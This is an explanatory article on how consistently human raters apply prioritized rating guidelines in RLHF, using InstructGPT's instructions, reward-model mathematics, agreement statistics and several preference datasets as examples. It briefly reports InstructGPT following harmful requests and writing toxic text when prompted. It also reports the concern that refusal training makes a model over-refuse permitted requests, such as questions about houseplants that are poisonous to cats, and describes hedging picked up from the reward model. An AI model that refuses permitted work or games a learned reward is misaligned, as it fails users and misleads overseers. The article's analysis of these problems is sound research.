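# How consistently human raters apply prioritized rating guidelines

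## What does it mean to apply a prioritized guideline consistently?

A large language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. After training a model to do this, companies usually adjust it with human feedback. They pay raters, whom many sources call labelers or annotators, to compare the model's answers to the same prompt, and they train the model further towards the kind of answer the raters preferred. Raters follow written guidelines that list the qualities of a good answer, such as being helpful and being true. Often one answer is better in every respect and the choice is easy. For cases where two qualities favour different answers, many guidelines include a priority rule that sets which quality decides.

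The training data contains only the raters' choices, not the priority rule. If raters misread the rule, forget it or quietly prefer something else, the model learns from what they chose.

### From a prompt to a reward model

The best-known case is InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI built from its earlier model GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how raters judged the models' responses. When a prompt asks for a summary of a news article, for example, the model writes several summaries. A rater grades the overall quality of each one from 1 to 7 and answers yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gives harmful advice. The rater then ranks all the summaries from best to worst and may mark ties.

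The ranking records an overall preference, a single verdict on which answer is better, all qualities considered. The yes-or-no questions are closer to separate ratings, with one verdict for each quality. OpenAI used the rankings for training. Raters ranked four to nine answers at a time, and each ranking breaks down into pairs, from 6 pairs for four answers to 36 for nine. OpenAI dropped the ties.

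From these pairs the company trained a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and one answer and returns a single number, the score. To get from choices to scores, developers need an assumption about how the two are related. The usual one, as Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, set out, is the Bradley–Terry model. In words: the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is the logistic function of A's score minus B's score. In symbols, for a prompt x,

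P(A preferred to B | x) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here r is the score and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change it.

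Training fits the reward model's scores to the raters' choices. For each pair, the loss (the quantity that training tries to make small) is −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)). The loss is about 0.31 if the chosen answer scores one point higher than the rejected one, and about 1.31 if it scores one point lower. In the second case, the training step adjusts the scores more strongly towards the rater's choice. The developers then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the original language model.

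The training data record which option in each pair the rater chose, but not why. Buyl and colleagues point out that the choice alone doesn't show how the rater balanced one principle against another. A choice that breaks the priority rule therefore looks the same in the data as one that follows it, and it can shift the scores just as much.

### Helpful, truthful, harmless

The three qualities that come up most often have fairly plain definitions in the guidelines that Ouyang and colleagues published.

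- A helpful answer follows the user's intention and helps them solve their task. If somebody words a question badly, the helpful answer deals with the question they meant to ask.
- A truthful answer contains accurate information and does not mislead. A truthful summary adds no details that are missing from the original text.
- A harmless answer does not cause physical, psychological or social harm to people, or damage to property, the environment or important institutions. Bad real-world advice fails this test.

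Suppose a user asks how to keep a basil plant alive on a windowsill. A short answer, that basil needs light and water, is true but nearly useless. A detailed answer explains how many hours of sun the plant needs, how to tell when the soil is dry and where to pinch the stems, but wrongly adds in passing that basil is native to Italy. These answers form a conflict pair, since the short answer is more truthful and the detailed one is more helpful. Say the short answer deserves 7 out of 7 for truthfulness and 2 for helpfulness, and the detailed answer deserves 6 for each. Which answer a rater should pick depends on the form of the priority rule.

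Under a **strict order**, the rater compares the answers on the top quality and looks at the next quality only to break a tie. If truthfulness comes first, the short answer wins, 7 to 6, however useful the detailed answer is. Guidelines are rarely quite this strict. OpenAI came close in one set of instructions, where raters ranked continuations of sentence openings that could be rude or violent. As long as all the continuations were plausible, raters had to rank a slightly less toxic one above a slightly more plausible one, but OpenAI also told them to use their best judgement.

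For most tasks in the final evaluation of InstructGPT, OpenAI's raters had to put truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness. But they had to prefer the more helpful answer if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the task was not in a high-stakes field such as medicine or law. The detailed basil answer meets all these conditions, so raters should prefer it.

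Applying a prioritized guideline can mean weighing every quality against the others, with none automatically outranking another. Buyl and colleagues draw on the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who held that a rule either applies or does not, whereas a principle has weight and must be balanced against other principles. Under this approach, two raters can both follow the guideline and still choose different answers. If a detailed answer is four points more helpful than a short one but one point less truthful, a rater who values one point of truthfulness as much as three points of helpfulness picks the detailed answer. A rater who values it as much as five picks the short one.

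If the prompt instead asks for the dose of a painkiller for a small child and the grades stay the same, the short answer still wins under the strict order. Under the order with exceptions, the verdict changes to the short answer because the topic is now medical. If raters weigh the criteria against each other, the verdict changes only for those who decide that truth should count for more in medicine.

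Exceptions to a priority order also leave raters a good deal to weigh. They must judge for themselves where "slightly" ends and "much" begins. Buyl and colleagues call this latitude "alignment discretion." In their example, a user feels tired and has trouble concentrating. An answer could aim to be accurate, to refer the user to an expert, or to reduce the user's anxiety, all worthwhile goals. The preferred answer ranges from a blunt list of possible diseases to cheerful advice to get more sleep, depending on how the rater ranks these goals.

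### Consistent with whom, or with what?

Consistency can mean that two raters give the same verdict on the same pair, that one rater gives the same verdict when shown the pair again weeks later, or that a verdict is the one the written rule requires. Raters can easily be consistent in one of these senses but not another, so a study that measures one may provide very little evidence about the others.

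In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications on the quality of human labels and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on labelling projects. They borrow two terms from measurement theory: reliability, which is whether a measurement can be repeated by another person or by the same person at another time, and validity, which is whether it is correct. They found that teams rely on agreement between raters, partly because it is easy to calculate and partly because reviewers expect it. Several interviewees did so while acknowledging that high agreement doesn't guarantee correct labels.

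Researchers very rarely test the same rater twice. Harvey and colleagues cite a count of more than 80,000 papers in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language processing, of which 56 reported doing so. One interviewee doubted that anybody had ever done it. A repeat test can help distinguish a rater with a settled but unusual view, who will tend to give the same verdict twice, from one who slipped because of tiredness, who will often correct the slip the second time. However, researchers have not agreed on how long to wait between the two rounds, and a rater who remembers the earlier verdict may repeat it.

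Neither sort of reliability guarantees that raters follow the rule. Suppose two raters judge 200 conflict pairs under a strict order that puts truthfulness first, but both like long, detailed answers and always choose the more helpful answer over the more truthful one. They agree with each other on all 200 pairs, and if they repeat the work a month later, they agree with their own earlier choices too. But every verdict is a priority violation, a choice that goes against the stated rule on a conflict pair.

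Real cases will be less extreme, but raters may still agree for the wrong reasons because they share a habit, make the same guess about an unclear instruction, or believe the same false claim because it sounds right. James (2026) adds in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement statistics, that tight deadlines encourage quick rules of thumb, which may have the same effect. Conversely, if the guideline asks raters to weigh everything, two careful raters can disagree on many pairs while neither breaks the rule.

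This is why it helps to ask where a wrong or disputed label came from. Harvey and colleagues use "error" only for cases where the rater did not follow the instructions. They use "ambiguity" for cases where the instructions do not determine the right label, and "impossibility" for cases where the item does not contain enough information, such as a claim the rater cannot check. They also list "subjectivity", where the label depends on the rater's own values, and "identity", where the wrong sort of rater did the work, as when a crowdworker hands the task to a chatbot. Of these, only error is a failure to apply the rule.

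Errors can be random or systematic. A random error is a lapse that is equally likely in either direction and unrelated to the content of the answers. A systematic error recurs in one direction on one kind of item, like the preference for long answers described above. Random errors lower the agreement between raters, but systematic errors that all raters share do not, so agreement figures are least informative about the errors that would most distort a priority rule.

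### Measuring agreement

The simplest statistic is the agreement rate, the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. With more than two raters, researchers usually take the average over all possible pairs of raters. The trouble is that people who guess also agree some of the time. Chance-corrected statistics allow for this, and the most common is kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

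A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is no better than chance, and a negative value is worse than chance.

For example, two raters might choose between a left-hand and a right-hand answer, with the better answer on each side equally often, and agree on 73% of the pairs. They would agree on 50% if both tossed a coin, so kappa is (0.73 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.46. The same agreement would result if the raters reliably agreed on 46% of the pairs and tossed coins on the other 54%, matching on half of those.

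Other rating behavior could also produce this figure. If all the pairs are conflict pairs and each rater independently follows the priority rule 84% of the time, they will agree on about 73% of the pairs (0.84² + 0.16²). Agreement and kappa would be the same if each rater *broke* the rule 84% of the time.

In the other worked example, two raters label 200 answers as safe or unsafe. Each calls 90% of them safe, and they agree on 85% of the 200.

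| | Rater 2: safe | Rater 2: unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: safe | 165 | 15 | 180 |
| Rater 1: unsafe | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 180 | 20 | 200 |

The agreement rate, 85%, is higher than before. But two raters who each said "safe" at random nine times in ten would agree on 82% of the answers (81% both "safe" and 1% both "unsafe"), so kappa is (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.17.

Statisticians have argued for decades about whether kappa is too harsh in cases like this one, where it is 0.17. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, note that kappa can fall close to zero despite 85% agreement when nearly all the items fall in the same category. They recommend looking at each category separately. In the table, each rater flagged 20 answers as unsafe, but both flagged only 5 of the same answers, so agreement is 25% on "unsafe" and 92%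 on "safe". For a rule that puts harmlessness first, the 25% matters most, because a rater who does not see the harm has no reason to apply the rule.

Kappa also depends on how one defines chance agreement. The calculation can treat every label as equally likely to be guessed, or weight the guesses by how often each rater uses each label. Gwet's AC1 uses a different formula for chance agreement, which is steadier when one category is rare. It gives 0.82 for the table above. The same 200 answers can therefore yield 0.85, 0.82 or 0.17, and James warns against comparing scores across statistics. He also notes that the cut-offs for labels such as "moderate" or "substantial" agreement are not generally accepted.

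Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance. For two raters and unordered categories, its value is almost the same as kappa's, and in the table above it is also 0.17. Alpha works for any number of raters and for data with gaps, so it suits projects where each rater sees only some of the items. It can also treat a near miss as a smaller disagreement, so that 6 against 7 on a seven-point scale counts as less disagreement than 1 against 7.

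For numerical grades, researchers often use the intraclass correlation. *Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen, 2019) describes it as the variance of interest divided by the total variance. Here the variance of interest comes from real differences in quality between answers, and the rest comes from the raters and from noise. The statistic has a "consistency" version, which ignores a constant gap between raters, and an "absolute agreement" version, which counts it. If a lenient rater grades the safety of five answers 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, and a harsh rater grades them 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, the consistency version is 1.00 and the absolute agreement version is 0.83. The gap doesn't matter if the raters only rank the answers, because both produce the same ranking, but it does matter if the guideline sets a threshold. Under a rule that any answer below 4 for safety must lose,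 the lenient rater rules out one answer and the harsh rater rules out two.

A single unusual rater can also lower a group's average agreement. Vanbelle and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which five obstetricians classify 20 fetal heart rate recordings as normal or abnormal. On average, a pair of them agrees on 73% of the recordings, which gives a kappa of 0.46 if we assume 50% agreement by chance. One obstetrician calls far more recordings abnormal than the others do, and without that person average agreement rises to 88%. The sample is also small, and the 95% confidence interval for the kappa runs from 0.26 to 0.66.

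All these statistics are averages over all the items the raters judged, but a priority rule matters only on conflict pairs. If one comparison in ten is a conflict pair, raters who agree on 76% of the easy comparisons and only half of the conflict pairs still agree on 73% overall. To find out whether raters apply the rule, a researcher has to pick out the conflict pairs and determine, independently of the raters, which answer the rule favours on each. This requires judging which answer is truer or safer, and the people who make that judgement can be wrong too.

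## What did InstructGPT tell its raters to put first?

OpenAI told its InstructGPT raters to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when they ranked answers for the training data. It reversed that order when they compared the finished models, putting truthfulness and harmlessness first "since this is what we really care about" (Ouyang et al.).

### Why helpfulness came first in training

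The paper's example of a conflict is a user who asks for something harmful. The harmless response is often to refuse, so a developer who puts harmlessness first in training must also decide what the model should refuse. OpenAI left that decision to later work.

Part of the difficulty is that the same text can be harmful in one setting and useful in another. Insults from a shop's chatbot are harmful, but a developer may need thousands of them to train a filter for toxic language. OpenAI's customers built many different products on its models, with different levels of risk. Ouyang and colleagues therefore thought a model's refusals should probably be adjustable at the time of use, but training did not yet allow this. They also feared that a model trained to refuse would refuse too often. For instance, a model trained to refuse questions about poisons might not tell a cat owner which houseplants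 to avoid.

In *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the post that announced the InstructGPT models, OpenAI acknowledged that better instruction-following may make a model easier to misuse and that reliable refusal was still an open research problem.

These reasons are good ones for ranking helpfulness above harmlessness, but weaker ones for ranking it above truthfulness, because a model can usually answer a question accurately without refusing anything. Refusals become a problem again when the user asks for a falsehood, and the authors treat dishonest and harmful requests alike. But they give no separate reason for ranking helpfulness above truthfulness when the user asks an ordinary question and wants a correct answer.

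The order may have made little difference to most of those answers, because raters still had to consider truth and possible harm during training, and a true answer is usually more helpful. On tasks such as summarizing, where the model should use only the text it receives, InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But an average over all tasks can improve a great deal even if results get worse on the pairs where the guidelines conflict.

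### The evaluation rule, step by step

Ouyang and colleagues print a long excerpt from the instructions for the final evaluation. They only outline the training instructions, and mention no exceptions to putting helpfulness first. The evaluation rule has several parts, which a rater would apply roughly as follows.

1. Work out what the user wants, then judge how helpful, truthful and harmless each answer is.
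2. If one answer is more helpful and the other is more truthful and harmless, start by favouring the more truthful and harmless one.
3. Switch to the more helpful answer only if it is much more helpful, it is only slightly less truthful or harmless, *and* the task does not seem to belong to a high-stakes field. OpenAI's examples of such fields are loan applications, therapy, and medical or legal advice.
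4. If the answers are about equally helpful but are untruthful or harmful in different ways, ask which one is more likely to harm the end user, meaning the people whom the task will affect most in the real world. Rank that answer lower.
5. If the task does not make this clear, mark a tie.

For borderline cases, OpenAI asked raters to consider which answer they would want from a customer assistant helping them with the task. It acknowledged that the trade-offs can be hard and told them to use their best judgement.

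The rule groups truthfulness and harmlessness together, and the question about harm to the end user separates them only when the answers are similarly helpful. The numbered steps therefore don't clearly cover a choice between an answer that is false but safe and one that is true, rather dangerous and much more helpful. The rater has to fall back on the customer-assistant question. A rater who imagines being the customer may well prefer the more helpful answer, so the fallback could favour helpfulness, which the rule ranks last.

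### One request under both instructions

A user might write, "Write a paragraph for my loan application saying that I have been in my job for three years. I actually started in March." Answer A is a confident, polished paragraph that repeats the false claim of three years. Answer B gives the true starting date and suggests that the user mention earlier jobs to show a steady income.

Under the training instruction, the rater should choose A, the more helpful answer, because it does exactly what the user asked. The rater may dislike the lie, but truthfulness ranks below helpfulness.

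Under the evaluation instruction, the rater should choose B, which is preferred by default because it is more truthful and more harmless. Answer A might count as much more helpful, but it is more than slightly less truthful, since the lender will rely on the false date. Loan applications are also on OpenAI's list of high-stakes fields. Either point is enough to rule out the exception.

The two instructions should lead to the same choice on some of these pairs. Suppose a user wants a speech for a colleague's leaving party, and the livelier draft rounds nine years of service up to "almost a decade". Raters should prefer that draft under both instructions.

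If the loan pair is in the training data and raters choose A on 90% of pairs like it, a reward model that fits their choices under the Bradley–Terry model will score A higher by ln(0.9 / 0.1), or about 2.2 points. Under the evaluation rule, this preference is a priority violation, even though the raters who chose A followed OpenAI's instructions. More careful raters would make the problem worse, because they would choose A more often and widen the gap in scores. A more accurate reward model would not help, because it would reproduce the raters' choices more faithfully.

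Anyone who tests a reward model against a truthfulness-first rule therefore needs to know which instruction the raters had. Otherwise, they can't tell whether violations occurred because the raters followed a different rule, the raters were careless, or the training failed.

InstructGPT's behaviour fits this account. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that perhaps its greatest limitation was that it usually followed the user's instruction even when this could lead to real-world harm. When prompted to be as biased as possible, it wrote more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size. This doesn't prove that the priority order was the cause. OpenAI had also used example answers written by raters in an earlier stage of training, and Ouyang and colleagues report no comparison model trained on labels with the opposite order.

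OpenAI's researchers do link another habit, hedging, to what they told raters. They had asked raters to reward epistemic humility (admitting when one doesn't know), and they suspect that raters came to reward hedging more generally and that the reward model picked this up. When a user asked what happens if you fire a cannonball straight at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict the result, and mentioned obliterating the pumpkin only at the end.

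### Three conditions, 61%

To apply the exception in the evaluation rule, a rater must judge whether the more helpful answer is much more helpful, whether it is only slightly less truthful or harmless, and whether the task is high stakes. OpenAI published no agreement rates for these separate judgements, but suppose, for illustration, that two raters agree on each one 85% of the time. If agreement on one is independent of agreement on the others, the raters agree on all three only 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 61% of the time.

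Raters may still choose the same answer on the other 39% of pairs. They should choose the more helpful answer only if all three conditions hold. In the loan example, two raters might disagree about whether A is *much* more helpful, but both choose B because they can see that a loan application is high stakes. Their choices differ only if one rater thinks every condition holds and the other thinks at least one fails.

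How often this happens depends on how often the conditions hold. The table is based on three assumptions: the raters agree about which answer is more helpful and which is more truthful and harmless, they find a given condition met at the same rate, and the conditions are independent.

| How often each rater thinks a given condition holds | Raters agree on all three conditions | Raters choose the same answer |
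|---|---|---|
| 20% of pairs | 61% | 99% |
| 50% of pairs | 61% | 90% |
| 80% of pairs | 61% | 74% |

In the middle row, each rater finds all three conditions satisfied on 0.5³ = 12.5% of pairs. Both raters judge that any one condition holds on 42.5% of pairs, so both find all three satisfied on 0.425³ = 7.7%. So only the first rater chooses the more helpful answer on 4.8% of pairs, and only the second does on another 4.8%. Raters disagree most where the exception often applies, because when the conditions rarely hold, both choose the more truthful answer on nearly every pair.

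Independence is also a convenient assumption that is unlikely to hold. A rater who considers a topic high stakes will tend to see a small falsehood about it as more serious. If the disagreements about all three conditions fell on the same pairs, the raters would agree on all three 85% of the time. If the disagreements never overlapped, they would do so 55% of the time. Raters can also disagree before they reach the exception, for example if only one of them notices that the more helpful answer contains a mistake.

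### Who the raters were and how often they agreed

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance platform Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. In a screening test, candidates flagged sensitive prompts and answers, meaning any that might provoke strong negative feelings, and ranked several answers to customers' prompts. OpenAI compared their flags and rankings with those of its own researchers. Candidates also wrote answers to delicate prompts, and the researchers graded these answers from 1 to 7. Finally, candidates said for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to recognize sensitive speech. OpenAI asked this because it could not legally hire by demographic criteria.

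OpenAI's soft cutoffs for selecting raters were 75% agreement with the researchers on flagging, 75% agreement on rankings, and an average grade of 6 out of 7 for written answers. It made the final selection subjectively, partly because it had no way to score the self-assessment.

The test was somewhat relevant to priority rules, since it favoured people who notice harm. But Ouyang and colleagues do not say whether candidates had a priority rule to follow in the ranking task, or how many of the comparisons were conflict pairs. If conflict pairs made up less than a quarter of the comparisons, a candidate could disagree with the researchers on all of them and still reach 75% agreement.

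The raters received training and detailed written instructions for each task, and researchers answered their questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. In a voluntary, anonymous survey, all 19 respondents agreed that the instructions made their task clear, 11 of them strongly. Two raters can still interpret the same instruction differently even if both find it clear.

The training raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time (±1.5 points). OpenAI also hired "held-out" raters, who came from the same two companies but produced no training data and took no screening test. They agreed with one another 77.3% of the time (±1.3 points). OpenAI considers both rates quite high for such a complex task, and compares them with the 73% agreement among researchers in an earlier project on summaries.

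Surprisingly, the unscreened group agreed more. The margins of error don't overlap, so the difference is probably not due to chance, and the paper doesn't explain it. Perhaps the screening selected people who notice more potential problems and so have more to disagree about. The groups may also have judged different material. The held-out raters produced no training data, so their figure presumably comes from evaluations, while the training raters' figure could include rankings made under the helpfulness-first rule. In that case, the gap might reflect differences in the instructions or the answers rather than in the raters.

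Ouyang and colleagues do not report agreement separately for each instruction or for cases where instructions conflict. This is the main weakness of the case as evidence about how consistently raters apply priorities. OpenAI also revised the instructions during the project, including parts that were confusing or inconsistent, so an overall agreement rate may cover several versions.

The published agreement rates are averages, so they could easily hide low agreement on difficult pairs. Raters marked 6.9% of the prompts in the reward model's training set as containing sensitive content. If they agreed on only 50% of comparisons for these prompts and 75% of the rest, the overall rate would still be 73.3%. This calculation is only an illustration, because sensitive prompts are not the same as conflict pairs. A fluent but false summary can create a conflict even on an innocent topic.

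Most of the training comparisons had only one rater, to save money, so OpenAI could not tell from the labels where a second rater would have disagreed. One rater's reading of the guidelines could also affect many pairs at once. Suppose a rater ranks nine answers to a prompt, four helpful but harmful and five harmless but less helpful. Of the 36 resulting pairs, 20 compare a harmful answer with a harmless one, and that rater's understanding of the priority rule decides all 20.

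The training raters also took part in the final evaluation, so they had to reverse the order they were used to. Some may have kept favouring the more helpful answer out of habit. Held-out raters, who had not ranked answers for the training data, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the training raters. This is some evidence against a strong habit, which would probably have raised the training raters' preference for a model trained on their own choices. But the win rates cover every kind of comparison, so a habit that affected only pairs where the criteria conflicted might barely change them.

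### The question OpenAI stopped asking

Early in the project, raters also had to mark whether each answer was "potentially harmful". OpenAI dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the answer. Many of the prompts came from the Playground, a web page where customers try out models, rather than from finished products, and raters could not see where an answer would be used.

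OpenAI instead asked raters narrower questions: whether an answer contained sexual or violent content, whether it denigrated a protected group, and whether it would be inappropriate coming from a customer assistant. Raters can answer most of these from the text alone, and the last question gives them an imaginary context when the real one is missing.

Although OpenAI had removed speculation about harm from the questionnaire, harmlessness stayed in the priority rule, so raters still had to speculate when ranking answers. In the final evaluation, they had to judge whether one answer was slightly or considerably less harmless than another, and sometimes which of two answers was more likely to hurt somebody. The lack of an overall harm judgment for each answer also makes it harder to check whether a rater who ranked a harmful answer first had overlooked the harm, thought it slight, or ignored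 the rule.

OpenAI's toxicity evaluation, in which raters ranked continuations of sentence openings, came closer to allowing such a check. It covered three models and 1,729 prompts. Raters first scored each continuation for toxicity and for continuity, meaning how plausibly it carried on from the opening. When ranking, they were to put low toxicity ahead of small differences in plausibility, but only if all the continuations were plausible. The least toxic model, which had learned only from raters' example answers, came last in the rankings, but its continuations were also the least plausible. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that it may have written very short or broken text. Raters who ranked it last may therefore not have violated the instruction. A count of the individual pairs could settle the question, but Ouyang and colleagues report only averages.

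The instructions for this task also contained a slip. Raters scored continuity from 1 to 7, where 4 meant "somewhat plausible", but in the example explaining the priority rule, two plausible continuations "would get a continuity score of 2". The 2 is probably left over from an older scale, since another sentence still mentions scores from 0 to 2. Raters could reasonably read the written rule as putting low toxicity first even among continuations that barely made sense, or only among plausible ones.

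### OpenAI's priorities now

These instructions date from 2022 or earlier. OpenAI now publishes its priorities for model behavior in its Model Spec, which mainly ranks instructions by who gives them. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes hard safety rules that come first and that neither developers nor users can override. Truthfulness is a default that users and developers can override only with an explicit instruction. Neither of the InstructGPT orders matches the Model Spec's, which puts avoiding serious harm above a user's request but lets an explicit request outweigh truthfulness if it stays within the safety rules.

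In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five core values: faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). OpenAI calls faithfulness to intent the foundation, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and found the hierarchy of instructions fundamentally unchanged.

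The Spec describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, but OpenAI notes that the document does not fully describe how it trains them. Raters' instructions may still differ from the Spec, as the InstructGPT training instructions differed from what OpenAI said it really cared about.

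## How often do raters agree with one another and with themselves?

InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another on roughly 73% to 77% of comparisons. Other projects also published agreement figures, but these are hard to compare because some projects asked raters for an overall preference, others asked for separate ratings, and they measured agreement with statistics on different scales.

### One verdict or two

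The most direct comparison of the two kinds of rating comes from *Safe RLHF* (2023), in which researchers trained a chatbot to be both helpful and safe. A data-labelling firm supplied 70 crowdworkers, who had all matched the researchers' answer key at least 90% of the time in a test. They normally ranked answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for safety. To test the effect of separate rankings, the researchers also had crowdworkers give a single overall preference on answers from the first round of training, and kept the rest of the procedure the same.

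The crowdworkers agreed on 69.0% of comparisons for helpfulness and 66.5% for safety, but only 61.7% for overall preference. Overall agreement may be lower because raters also have to weigh the two qualities against each other. Two raters may both think that answer A is more helpful and answer B is safer, yet disagree about which quality matters more. With separate ratings, the developer makes that decision instead of each rater.

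Having a program apply a strict safety-first order to each rater's separate rankings improves agreement only modestly. If there are no ties on safety, the safety ranking decides every pair, so two raters' final verdicts match 66.5% of the time, 5 percentage points more than when raters are asked for one verdict. The raters would still disagree on a third of the pairs because they disagree about which answer is safer.

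*BeaverTails* (2023), an earlier safety dataset, reported a similar result. Its crowdworkers at first judged whether each answer was safe and ranked the answers in a single step. When the project split this into two stages, their agreement with the researchers in quality checks rose by about 15%. Agreement rose from 60–70% to around 90% over two months, and practice and feedback may account for part of that.

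### Figures on different scales

For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta had three raters compare each pair of answers for helpfulness on a seven-point scale, using about 4,000 prompts. Their agreement, measured by Gwet's AC2, a version of AC1 that gives partial credit for near misses, ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 depending on which two models they were comparing. In *Clarify User Expertise* (2026), a study of chatbots that adapt to how much a user knows, raters scored one whole conversation at a time, with separate ratings from 1 to 5 for accuracy, comprehensibility and satisfaction. AC2 for those three ratings ranged from 0.52 to 0.87. Scoring a conversation is a different task from choosing between two answers, so comparing the AC2 figures reveals little about whose raters were more careful.

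*SHARD* (Manoranjan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) includes a small check of rater agreement on 50 pairs of answers to sensitive prompts. Three crowdworkers from Amazon Mechanical Turk chose the more helpful answer in each pair or called a tie. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.48. The paper notes that all three raters gave different verdicts on only one pair. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because at least two of the three would match 78% of the time if they picked at random among the three options.

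Kappa can be very low when nearly all verdicts are the same, even if raters almost always agree. *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark that tests when a chatbot should use what it remembers about a user, includes an extreme case. Two raters checked the test materials. On one question, asked about 400 situations, they agreed 99.25% of the time and kappa was 0.985. On another, one rater accepted all 200 pairs and the other accepted 199, so they agreed 99.5% of the time, but kappa was zero.

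Nvidia's HelpSteer datasets use a weighted kappa in which the penalty grows with the square of the distance between two verdicts. This suits scores but can be misleading for preferences. On a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", a swing from "A slightly better" to "B slightly better" counts as only a quarter of the largest possible disagreement, even though it reverses the label for a reward model trained on which answer won.

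For *HelpSteer2* (2024), about 1,000 raters scored individual answers on several qualities. Weighted kappa for helpfulness was 0.465 at first and rose to 0.706 after the labelling company put every rating through at least two human reviews. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports 0.389 from the individual ratings, including items that the released dataset leaves out because raters disagreed too much. That figure is based on preferences derived from pairs of scores, so it may not measure quite the same judgement as the 0.706, but leaving out the most disputed items was bound to raise agreement.

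*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports a weighted kappa of 0.890 for 40,476 overall preferences, much higher than the other weighted kappas. Specialists rated the items on code, science and languages other than English, which may explain part of the difference. But the figure describes the finished dataset, and HelpSteer2 shows how much review and filtering can change measured agreement.

| Source | What raters judged | Raters | Statistic | Result |
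|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Safe RLHF* | Overall preference | Team of 70 | Agreement rate | 61.7% |
| *Safe RLHF* | Helpfulness; safety | Team of 70 | Agreement rate | 69.0%; 66.5% |
| *Llama 2* | Which answer is more helpful | 3 per comparison | Gwet's AC2 | 0.37–0.55 |
| *Clarify User Expertise* | Three qualities, scored separately | Several per conversation | Gwet's AC2 | 0.52–0.87 |
| Manoranjan and colleagues | Which answer is more helpful | 3 per pair | Fleiss' kappa | 0.48 |
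| *HelpSteer2* | Helpfulness of one answer | About 1,000 in total | Weighted kappa | 0.465, then 0.706 after review |
| Zhang and colleagues, HelpSteer2 | Preference worked out from scores | 3–5 per pair | Weighted kappa | 0.389 |
| Zhang and colleagues, MultiPref | Overall preference | 4 per pair | Weighted kappa | 0.268 |
| *HelpSteer3-Preference* | Overall preference | Generalists and specialists | Weighted kappa | 0.890 |

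Some projects instead test how stable the group's preferences are. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertisements in chatbot answers, repeatedly split its ratings into random halves and compared the preferences in each half. The reliability was 0.975 for answers that labelled the advertisement and 0.966 for those that did not. A group average can be this stable even if individuals are erratic. If every rater follows a rule 60% of the time, two of them agree on only 52% of conflict pairs, barely above the 50% expected by chance. But in a large dataset, each half will show the rule winning about 60% of the time.

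### Why raters split

Zhang and colleagues also studied what raters disagree about, using the datasets HelpSteer2 and MultiPref. MultiPref contains about 10,000 pairs of answers, most of them based on real users' requests, and four raters compared each pair. Zhang and colleagues call a pair "diverging" if raters preferred different answers, unless all the verdicts were ties or slight preferences. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs were diverging, compared with 24% in HelpSteer2. In 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2, each answer had at least one rater who considered it *significantly* better.

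The researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement. A pair can have more than one cause. The table shows the most common causes and those closest to a priority rule.

| Cause of the split | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length or level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, for instance in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
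| Errors and made-up content | 14% | 24% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |

Most of these splits don't involve a conflict between truth, safety and helpfulness. One user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two answers were 356 and 53 words long. Raters can reasonably disagree about which is better, and no rule about truthfulness will help them choose. The safety cases are closer to conflict pairs. In one, a user asked for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, and one answer said there were none while the other offered some.

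Two raters can disagree about an error because one of them misses it, or because both see it but disagree about how much it matters. Only the second is a disagreement about priorities, and it should not happen under a strict truthfulness-first order. The raters here had no such order to apply and simply gave a preference or a helpfulness score, so their disagreement does not show that anyone broke a rule.

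Identifying why raters disagreed also requires judgement. Three of the researchers independently classified 50 further pairs from each dataset, and their kappa was just under 0.6. If people who designed the categories disagree this often about the causes, it will be difficult to tell which disagreements in a large dataset are priority violations.

Raters' own explanations give a different impression. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) added overall preferences to the earlier scores and had raters write down their reasons, which a language model then sorted. Apart from the five qualities that raters had already scored, 90.1% of the reasons mentioned something closely related to those qualities, and only 5.9% mentioned style. The figure for style is low partly because length and complexity are among the five scored qualities and so don't count as style. The instructions also told raters to concentrate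 on substance, and raters may have done so or may have learned which reasons to give.

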